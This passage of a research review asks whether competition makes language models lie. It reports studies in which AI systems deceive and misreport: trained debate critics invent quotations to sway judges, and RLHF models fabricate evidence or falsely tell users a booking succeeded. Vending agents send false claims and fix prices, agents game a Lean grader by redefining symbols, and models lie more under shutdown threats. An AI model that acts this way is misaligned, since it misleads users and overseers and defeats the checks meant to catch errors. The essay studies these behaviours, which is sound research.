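Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that lies, since the developer keeps only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. However, the solver and critic are the same model, and roughly half of the training in the two-turn debate goes into the critic's role, so the developer deploys a model that has practised making false objections. Kenton and colleagues leave the effect of debate training on deception in other settings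 to future work.

One experiment used a worse judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to respond in fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The judge was easily swayed, even though it could have checked the quotations against the solution in front of it.

Letting the solver reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, replies had shown no benefit. These results give limited support to the second prediction, that lying is rewarded less when a rival can expose it. The solver's replies also used words in capital letters and accusations, so they may have worked partly by matching the critic's tone.

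### When the judge gets worse and the solver gets better

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a separate experiment that seems at first to contradict the DeepMind result. According to Kenton and colleagues, they also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge, and the solver's accuracy rose. But the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, so reward hacking got worse during debate training.

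A judge can get worse without the solver getting worse, because the solver learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. If the judge accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, being right is worth a − b. Some invented cases show how this differs from the judge's overall accuracy:

| Situation | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Reward for being right (a − b) |
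|---|---|---|---|
| The judge reads solutions carefully | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| The solver has learned to charm the judge | 97% | 90% | 0.07 |
| The critic attacks everything | 35% | 5% | 0.30 |
| The critic always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When a critic attacks every answer, the judge rejects most of the right ones, but the solver still has a much stronger incentive to be right than if it had persuaded the judge to side with it. If the critic always wins, however, the solver's reward no longer depends on its answer. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without word limits but rose in the experiment by Wells and colleagues. Some false criticism could be tolerable if the only goal is a better solver, but not if the debate itself is used to check an answer.

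Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve and judge before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the model's private reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A critic gains little from honest work if there are few real errors to find and it can do little reasoning to find them.

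This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Critics in the DeepMind study also exploited the judge when they had no word limit, even though the problems were harder and the critics could reason as long as they wanted. With a weak enough judge, they bluffed despite the word limit. So spurious criticism doesn't require easy problems. The two experiments also used different models and training methods, and we don't yet know how much each difference contributed. Training the same model on easy and hard problems, each with and without a word limit, would separate two of the leading explanations.

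### A rival that can't reply

Kenton and colleagues also tried competition without a critic. The judge compared two solutions to the same problem, and the one it picked received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. This setup resembles El and Zou's training on an audience's choice between two pitches. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge rated one solution at a time.

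Comparing two solutions thus made reward hacking worse when neither replied to the other, while a critic that could point out errors reduced it. The second prediction implies this pattern. But the paired comparison was only a preliminary test, and a critic adds a rival but also gives the judge extra information.

The word limit provides weak evidence for the first prediction, that competition increases lying mainly by raising the expected reward from it. The critic kept the same opponent and the same reward for each vote, but the limit made it harder to win votes through length, and the critic stopped dominating. This is what we would expect if the reward for misleading the judge matters more than rivalry. However, the limit also restricts honest arguments, and the researchers didn't count false claims. No version added a rival while keeping the expected reward from lying constant.

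The critic may instead help simply by drawing the judge's attention to errors, even without training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selecting among samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers then calculated how often the solver would be right if it submitted whichever of 10 or 20 solutions did best with the judge, and how that would change if the critic also chose its most damaging critique.

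On the programming problems, selecting solutions the judge rated highly lowered accuracy when there was no critic. Adding a critic reduced this loss, but selecting the strongest critiques did not measurably change accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where extra reasoning helped more than debate did.

In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, preliminary runs with fixed critics did no better than single-player training, and some did worse. The difference may come from the amount of optimisation, since choosing the best of 20 answers can't exploit a fixed critic as thoroughly as a long training run could. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver has learned to beat the ordinary one. Its test also used only 28 problems, so it could have missed a small benefit.

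### Which judges benefit

A critic can only help a judge that uses the critique well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The study compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and nobody responds. The score in the table weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

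| Debater and judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

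In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking once it had a critique to read, and tended to summarise it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it knows more than the judge and the judge checks its claims. Both conditions held in three pairs and failed in two, so the study can't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post by the same researchers about this work, reports that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. With simpler instructions to the judge, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points.

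The critics in this study received no reward for winning, and their mistakes were mostly missed errors. Kenton and colleagues' trained critics instead invented errors in correct work. A test with untrained critics can therefore show whether a judge uses honest help well, but not how it handles a critic that has learned to mislead it.

Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of factual claims about unfamiliar science and technology. The share of human judges who chose the correct claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after, when people heard a single advocate that defended the true claim in some sessions and the false one in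 others.

Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small Gemma 3 model's fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. These judges mostly knew the answers already, so they had less to gain than the humans. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was more accurate than the humans were after their improvement.

The different starting points explain only part of the contrast. When Carro and colleagues told half of the model judges to begin with a false belief, accuracy before the debate was close to 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 60% but did not improve Claude Sonnet 4's. The advantage human judges got from debate over a single advocate is also uncertain, because with about a hundred people in each condition, a nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance.

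### Whether the truth is easier to argue

Debate can reward honesty only if true positions are easier to defend than false ones. Early evidence for debate was strongest when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models argue about a text that the judge could not read. Debate made the judge more accurate, and choosing more persuasive debaters improved accuracy further. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues included tasks without this information gap, and on those tasks debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

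In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about texts the judge could not see. Each debater had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not raise it. A model can therefore get better at arguing for both true and false answers and still help the judge, if it improves more at arguing for the true ones.

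Selection for winning can favour deceptive styles even when judges become more accurate on average. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) started with 35 written debating strategies, grouped into styles such as rationality, authority and deception. Over 20 generations, the researchers dropped the losing half of the strategies in most styles and had a model write variations on the winners. In one run, strategies that won more debates also tended to produce more accurate verdicts (a correlation of 0.892). That figure includes strategies deliberately kept bad as a control, which probably makes the correlation stronger than it is among serious competitors.

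In another run, rational strategies led until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. Two generations in a single run are not enough to show that deception would have kept its lead. The original instructions for the deceptive style included "You lie" and "You invent data". Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective because it can encourage deception.

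A true position may also differ from the one a model believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied 145 moral dilemmas and questions without agreed answers. They established each model's view by asking repeatedly and in different words, then had it argue for and against that view. All four models won more often when they argued for their stated view. But when they could choose a side and knew the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side.

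Sincere arguments may have done better because the judge already agreed with them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whoever was arguing for it. Language models learn from similar text, so the debaters' opinions probably often matched the judge's. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without being told which ones matched the debater's beliefs, it generally rated the insincere arguments as clearer and more relevant. Repeating the debates with judges that hold opposite views would show whether sincere arguments are more persuasive in general or only when the judge already agrees with them.

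## Lying in competitive evaluations without further training

Companies already use trained models as buyers, sellers and negotiators. Most of these models don't learn from their wins and losses during use, but how often they already deceive still matters because later training on winners could amplify it. In 2026, several research teams measured the rate of deception in simulated markets and games.

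### Rival vending businesses

The most detailed of these tests uses Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from Andon Labs. Several models, usually four, run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, buys stock from outside suppliers and sets its own prices. The agents can see one another's prices and stock, trade goods and money, and send private emails. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 20 runs with 13 models.

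Each agent's score is its own profit, so the Arena isn't strictly a tournament. The agents share customers, so one agent's sale is often another's loss, but they can all gain by fixing prices at the customers' expense. The agents had instructions to run the business profitably, with no mention of deception or collusion. Those instructions may not be neutral, though. In the solo version of the benchmark, agents have been told to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance, which a model could read as permission to lie.

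Li and colleagues classified the emails in three stages:

- Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each email, with the names of the models hidden, and looked for threats, manipulation, false claims and collusion on retail prices. Agents that pooled their orders from a supplier counted as cooperating normally.
- A model then listed the claims that the simulator's records could settle, such as a price or a past payment, and an ordinary program checked them. An email with a materially false claim counted as misaligned even if the first stage had passed it.
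- Finally, a model read a summary of the sender's reasoning from just before it sent the email, without seeing the email itself, and looked for a plan to mislead.

The second stage is the most trustworthy because it uses the records to determine what is false. The first stage is much less sensitive. On 50 emails that one of the researchers labelled, it caught four of the seven misaligned emails and wrongly flagged one of the other 43.

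Li and colleagues classified 325 emails as misaligned, or 12.6% (95% interval 8.9 to 16.6%). Of these, 211 were classed as false factual claims, and about a fifth of the 325 involved collusion. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs, and 59 of the 79 individual businesses sent at least one. When they repeated the whole procedure with judges from Google and OpenAI, the rates were 11.5% and 10.4%.

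### Lies, mistakes and unkept promises

Most of the false claims were about the past. The program found 137 false claims about payments and 70 about transfers of goods. An agent could check any payment in its bank ledger, and in 73% of cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The payment claims were lies because the agents' records contradicted them.

The false claims may not have been deliberate. Li and colleagues had reasoning summaries for 131 of the emails with false claims, and none showed a plan to mislead. The other two judges found such a plan in 3 to 5% of the false-claim emails they audited. In the other categories, mainly collusion, the reasoning confirmed intent in 33 of 87 emails. These counts are minimums because a summary can leave out a motive. Checking whom the errors favour could help separate confusion from dishonesty, since a confused agent should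 sometimes claim to owe more than it does, while a dishonest one should rarely do so.

The first two stages found nothing wrong with 69 emails in which the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something. The 12.6% doesn't include these emails, so it leaves out some of the clearest cases of deliberate deception.

It also leaves out broken promises, because an email counts as misaligned only for what it says. Li and colleagues checked 525 promises to send money or goods. Agents kept 57% of those in misaligned emails but only 31% of those in neutral ones. The neutral emails contained about 320 unkept promises, nearly as many as there were misaligned emails. Some of these were probably offers that the other side turned down, but counting every unkept promise as deception would have produced a very different rate.

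### Dishonest rivals and empty shelves

The third prediction was that agents lie more when their rivals have lied. In the Arena, if any of the last five emails an agent had received from a rival was misaligned, the agent had 1.65 times the odds of sending a misaligned email back (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18). An agent that otherwise misleads in 10% of its emails would then mislead in about 15.5%. The association was weaker, with an odds ratio of 1.42, when Li and colleagues compared each agent only with its own usual behaviour.

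This fits the prediction, but retaliation isn't the only explanation. Price fixing requires two agents, so a proposal and an acceptance produce two misaligned emails, even though neither agent has deceived the other. If two agents are confused about the same payment, both may make false claims about it. A better test would have a scripted rival send false claims to randomly chosen agents and true ones to the rest.

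The fourth prediction was that agents in a weak position would lie more. Agents whose stock was in the lowest quarter for their run had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned email (1.09 to 2.29), but this association was no longer statistically significant with labels from either of the other two judges. In an exploratory breakdown, the odds of making false claims were almost unchanged, with an odds ratio of 1.07 (0.70 to 1.63). The increase came mainly from manipulation, such as false urgency or pressure on a struggling rival. The odds of manipulation were 8.6 times as high, though this estimate is very imprecise (2.6 to 39).

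So agents that were short of stock may have misled others more, but they didn't detectably lie more. Low stock is also a poor measure of losing, because an agent can run out by selling well. Falling revenue is closer to the prediction, and it had no detectable effect, but Li and colleagues could calculate it for only 196 emails, too few to rule out a large effect. There is therefore no clear sign here yet that agents cheat more when they are losing, as the human evidence suggests people do.

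The odds of misalignment fell by about 10% every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their starting level by the end of the year. Bankruptcies among the worst offenders can't fully explain this decline, since it also appeared within individual agents. The agents may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine.

Li and colleagues ranked 12 models by their profits in the solo version, as a measure of capability, and found almost no correlation with the rate of misalignment (−0.07). With only 12 models, however, the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The ranking also leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest rate, 38.1%, but no solo run. Stronger models were no more likely to direct misaligned emails at weaker ones.

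### Whether lying paid in the Arena

Li and colleagues also compared the Arena with solo runs of the same models, but they compared only profit and operations, not lying. Average profit was $1,447 with rivals and $3,076 without. Solo agents have no competitors to email, but they do write to suppliers, so researchers could check those emails for lies in both versions. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether competition causes the models to mislead one another in the Arena.

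Li and colleagues also did not measure whether misaligned emails raised profits. Reports on individual models are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed no deception that Andon Labs could find, but earned less. The newer Claude Fable 5 returned to the old tactics. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it was the only one of three models in the Arena to initiate price collusion.

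Honest models have also won. Distill Intelligence's *andon labs*, a summary of Andon Labs' work, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without deception. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first in a July 2026 round with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Opus 5 paid $8.54 in customer refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655.

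These models differ in business skill as well as honesty, so we can't tell from their balances how much lying earned them. Opus 5 might have earned even less if it hadn't broken its truces, or more if its rivals had trusted it. To find out, researchers could run the same model twice and, in one run, correct the false claims in its emails before they are delivered.

### Games with announced intentions

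Three other tests from 2026 compare what agents announce with what they then do. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbours, and drew on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. In most versions, each agent could declare whom it would attack on the next turn.

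In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played six classic games, one decision at a time. The researchers told the model its own public promise and the other players' promises, and the model then chose its action in private. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues put agents in groups of five that paid into a common pool. In many versions, one agent was a manager that could punish and reward the others.

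| Test | What the researchers checked | Share false or broken | Did it raise the agent's own score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench Arena | Claims about prices, stock and past actions | 8% of all emails | Not measured |
| Sustainability game | Declared attacks | 44%, or 65% with permission to lie | Not measured for individual agents |
| Promise-breaking games | Promises that the researchers assigned | 57% on average | Often, if the others kept their promises |
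| Hierarchical games | Stated contributions to the pool | 13% for Alibaba's Qwen Plus, far less for the other models | Not measured separately from withholding tokens |

An agent that names a target and then attacks someone else may have lied, or it may have changed its plan when the situation changed. The high figures in the middle of the table therefore don't mean that these agents were more dishonest than those in the Arena. In the sustainability game, most mismatches were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different neighbour. The most harmful kind, a declaration of peace followed by an attack, made up only about 0.4 to 2% of declarations. Telling agents they were allowed to lie mainly increased target switching, from 17% to 34%.

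The promises in Shi and colleagues' games are different because the models did not choose to make them. In one game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to contribute to a pool, which grows by half before the players split it equally. GPT-5 broke its promise in 83% of cases. A model that always contributed nothing would break its promise at the same rate, since only one of the six possible promises is zero. GPT-5 apparently chose the action with the highest payoff and ignored the promise. When Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises, most of it showed little or no awareness that a promise was involved. This is quite different from promising in order to deceive, although another player who relied on the promise would lose just as much.

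### Who gained from the broken promises

In Shi and colleagues' games with three players, each token in the pool returns half a token to the player who contributed it. A player who promises five tokens and gives none earns 2.5 tokens more than by keeping the promise, as long as the other two keep theirs. If all three break their promises, each ends up with 5 tokens instead of the 7.5 they would have had by keeping them.

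The models took 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38% of those where the group lost out. The gap may reflect concern for others, but it could also come from other differences between the games, since the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different ones. Payoffs depended on amounts rather than rank, so models can evidently break more than half of their promises even when they have nobody to beat.

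In the sustainability game, average survival was 40% when agents had permission to lie and 26% when they didn't. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, the figures were 47% and 32%. These are averages for whole populations, so they can't show whether the agents that lied outlived the ones that didn't. They also can't properly test the third prediction, because Bhandary and colleagues didn't compare agents that had honest neighbours with agents that had dishonest ones. The overall rate of false declarations was about the same whether or not agents could see their neighbours' past truthfulness.

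In the hierarchical games, an agent that keeps a token instead of contributing it gains 0.68 tokens before any punishment, whether or not it promised to contribute. Making the promise increases the agent's earnings only if it persuades others to contribute more, and Seyedin and colleagues didn't measure whether it did. Groups made up entirely of Qwen, the least honest model, earned the least.

The most competitive part of these games is the election of the manager, which only one candidate can win. When the job came with a salary of five tokens a round, agents offered more private deals in exchange for votes. Qwen's offers rose from 12 to 26 per 100 turns, and three models that had made none began to make them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's offers rose only from 20 to about 24, and GPT-4o never made any. Offering a deal isn't lying, but agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could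 trace. The increase in offers fits the first prediction, since the prize grew while the rivals stayed the same. The support is weaker because Seyedin and colleagues didn't report whether the salary also raised the share of deals that agents broke.

Accountability made a small difference. When everyone could see whom the manager punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 3 broke none of their stated intentions. When punishment was anonymous, they broke 2 to 4%. Qwen broke about 21% either way. The manager could see every contribution in both versions, so the chance of getting caught was the same. The versions differed only in what the group learned afterwards. With about five trials per condition and no margins of error, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

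### Leaderboards as tournaments among developers

In the Arena and these games, the models are the contestants. On a leaderboard based on votes, the contestants are the companies that build them. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings R, chosen so that

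chance that model A beats model B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. Much of the publicity goes to whoever is at the top, so for developers this works like a tournament judged by the voters.

A developer can improve its leaderboard position by entering many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, through luck alone. Fresh votes on the winning version would remove that advantage, but not any advantage it has because voters actually prefer it, for whatever reason.

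Meta's launch of Llama 4 in April 2025 showed how much tuning a model to appeal to voters can raise its ranking on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Meta advertised a second-place rating for an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters.

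If anyone deceived the public in the Llama 4 episode, it was Meta, not the model. Meta's announcement accurately called the ranked model an experimental chat version, but readers could easily conclude that the model they were getting had come second. A model deceives voters when its answer gives them a false belief that wins their vote. The episode doesn't show that this happened, because voters may simply have liked a chattier style. Either kind of deception can occur without the other. A company can honestly report the score of a model that won by bluffing, or mislead the public by reporting only the luckiest of a truthful model's scores.

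A model's false claims can win votes because most visitors won't check an answer before voting. In 2025 the site began adjusting its main ranking for length and formatting, which reduces the reward for a showy style but not for a confident falsehood. By 2026 it had become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so some of the developers whose models it ranks are also its customers.

Rankings of agents, such as Vending-Bench, connect the two kinds of deception. If a model earns more by lying to a supplier, its developer moves up the ranking, even if nobody at the company wanted the lie or knows about it. Votes record only which answer somebody preferred, but Andon Labs reads the Vending-Bench transcripts and publishes the misconduct it finds, which gives developers a reason to care how their models made the money.

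## Deception without a rival, and how to isolate the effect of competition

A model can give a false answer to beat a rival on a leaderboard, but it can also win approval with a false answer when it has no rival. If models become just as deceptive when they train without a rival, competition may not be the cause.

### Training on people's approval

The best evidence from human evaluators comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

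The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the main reward. For the reading questions, the reward came from a second model that predicted what people would approve of. One version learned from ratings of single answers and another from Chatbot Arena votes between two answers. For the programming tasks, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators usually ran only a few simple ones.

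People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for an argument or ten for a program, and earned more money for correct verdicts. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
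|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of single answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes between two answers | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. They became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer, and their faulty programs became harder to read. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The wrong answers aren't necessarily lies, since the model may have been unable to detect the errors, but they left people with false beliefs that led them to approve the answers.

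The two versions of the reading experiment allow a rough comparison of absolute and relative feedback. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points when the feedback was ratings of single answers and by 23.5 points when it was votes between two answers, so there is no sign that the comparative votes made the model more misleading. However, the votes came from different people and concerned unrelated conversations, and both reward models scored one answer at a time during training.

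Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on the correct answers. People's acceptance of wrong answers then rose much less, which suggests that the main problem was the gap between what people approved of and what was true. On the reading task, however, part of the difference arose because this reward ignored the model's arguments, so they stayed unconvincing.

### Training on users' ratings

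Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found clearer cases of lying. They trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with no other assistant competing for the ratings. In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

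Filtering the training data changed the form of the deception. When a second model removed harmful conversations, the assistant stopped making false claims about bookings but began to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Models trained on hidden-role games similarly moved from checkable falsehoods to accusations that nobody could refute. The assistant changed because of a filter, so this shift doesn't require a rival either.

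The model could also restrict its bad behaviour to a small group of users. In a therapy scenario, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change in that model.

Both studies are consistent with the results for Wei and colleagues' prosecutor and for the solver in single-player debate training. A model can gain from deception without a rival, as long as it can fool the judge. The increase in deception that El and Zou found after training on an audience's choices may therefore come mostly or entirely from the audience's mistakes rather than from rivalry. This is only a possibility, because none of these studies compares its setup with an otherwise identical competitive one.

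### Cheating among cooperating agents

Deception can also spread among agents that are supposed to help one another. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind asked 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in the proof language Lean. The researchers told the agents to collaborate and not to cheat. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another and study a shared library, which automatically received every submission that passed the grader.

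In just under an hour, the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols. The text of the theorem stayed the same, so the grader accepted the proof. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through the library and the agents had gone through the remaining problems. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited others' work, boycotted the exploit or filed complaints.

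The library worked much like training on winning outputs, but without changing the model's weights. It collected whatever passed a fallible grader and gave it to other agents to learn from. This fits the fifth prediction, that selecting winners spreads deceptive strategies, and shows that this can happen even when the winners don't have to beat a rival.

The objections matter for the second prediction, that lying is rewarded less where a rival can expose it. Debate rewards a critic for defeating its opponent, but these agents exposed cheating by their own collaborators without any such reward. Their objections didn't save the problem set. The experiment may also have involved competition. Under their instructions, agents that cheated would get "zero credit", which suggests that each submission earned credit, and the agents may have raced for the remaining problems.

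### Pressure and stakes in the prompt

Models given no extra training also deceive more when a prompt gives them a reason or an opportunity to, with or without a competitor. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks with identical facts. One version of each task is neutral, and the other adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to go unnoticed or a conflict between goals. All nine models tested deceived more with the additions. When reporting the results of tool use, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 2.2% of neutral tasks and 36.8% of the others. Some of the incentives involve rankings, but the benchmark groups these with other rewards, so its results don't isolate the effect of competition.

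The fourth prediction is that losing agents lie more, but failure alone may have a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of cheating among three models from 68% to 86%. These models were failing at a task and had no rival. The criticism alone might also explain the increase.

The wording of a threat can affect deception more than the contest does. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose an object and answer questions about it. They then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that denied every object had contradicted its own choice. When the prompt only explained what counted as losing, models did this in at most 1.3% of games. When the prompt added that a loser would be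 shut down, the rate rose to 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Qwen3-235B, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. A shutdown threat made no difference in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*.

Studies of competition often combine rivalry with larger stakes and a threat of removal. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary group discussions with ones where the prompt announced a zero-sum game, a single winner and the removal of losers from the platform. In discussions of social topics, a score for factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and exaggeration and aggression became much more common. Any of the three could have caused the drop.

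### The nearest existing experiment

No published experiment on language models seems to have changed only the payoff scheme, from an agent's own score to its rank or winner-take-all, while keeping the task, the judge and the benefit of lying the same. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) varied how a simulated labour market paid the same agents for the same tasks, but it compared flat fees with performance pay to study investment in skills, not honesty.

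Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, come closest to isolating the effect of competition. Six agents each found material for a query and reported how confident they were that it was relevant. The researchers kept the material and each agent's initial confidence the same, then asked for a final report under different payoff rules. When the two highest reports were selected, agents reported confidence 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than they did under a neutral request.

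Adding a reward for accuracy reduced the increase to 0.070. It didn't remove the exaggeration, because a small overstatement can win a whole place. Overstating by d lowers the expected accuracy score by d², so with equal weights it pays whenever

b > d²

where b is the value of selection. An agent that needs an extra 0.1 to get in gives up only 0.01.

In a separate comparison, the agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report. With the accuracy reward alone, 75% of eligible agents exaggerated enough to cross the cutoff for selection. When the rules also subtracted the value of being selected, only 2% did. Exaggeration nearly disappeared once it no longer raised an agent's payoff, even though the agents still competed for two places. This supports the first prediction, that competition matters mainly by changing how much an agent gains from lying. It is weaker evidence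 against a desire to win, since the agents may have just picked the largest number in a table.

The missing comparison would keep the return and remove the rivals. Zhou and colleagues' neutral request removed both.

### A test with three conditions

That comparison could follow the lottery experiment of Dato and colleagues. An agent would receive a private inspection record, marked PASS a third of the time and FAIL otherwise, and report the result to a program that awards credits. The researchers would use the same three conditions with a prize of 100 credits: a contest between two agents, an agent alone against a matched random draw, and the same draw with a passive bystander agent that receives the credits whenever the reporting agent doesn't.

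As in the lottery, a false PASS is worth the same in every condition, here 50 credits on average. Unlike Dato and colleagues, the researchers could read each private record and count the lies directly. The main explanations then predict different results:

| Explanation | Contest compared with bystander | Alone compared with bystander | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the return on a lie matters | No difference | No difference | A larger prize increases lying equally in all conditions |
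| Desire to win | More lying in the contest | No difference | The gap remains if the rival can't lie |
| Expecting the rival to lie | More lying in the contest | No difference | The gap disappears if a program reports the rival's true result |
| Concern for whoever loses | No difference | More lying alone | The gap disappears if the bystander receives a fixed payment |

To test how much the fallible judge matters, the researchers could add inspections to all three conditions. If the program catches 60% of lies and fines the agent 100 credits for each one it catches, without changing who wins, the agent loses 10 credits on average by lying. If agents lie because the judge is fallible, lying should fall sharply in every condition. If a strong preference for winning also matters, some lying should remain in the contest.

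The estimates for people were 31% when acting alone and 36% in the contest. Detecting a difference that small would take about 1,400 FAIL records per condition. Collecting that many from a language model costs little, but the researchers would also need many different tasks and phrasings, as the 45 human experiments showed.

### Running the test with training

The prompting version would show how a model responds to a rival without further training. The training version would use reinforcement learning to train separate copies of the model in each condition, with credits as the reward.

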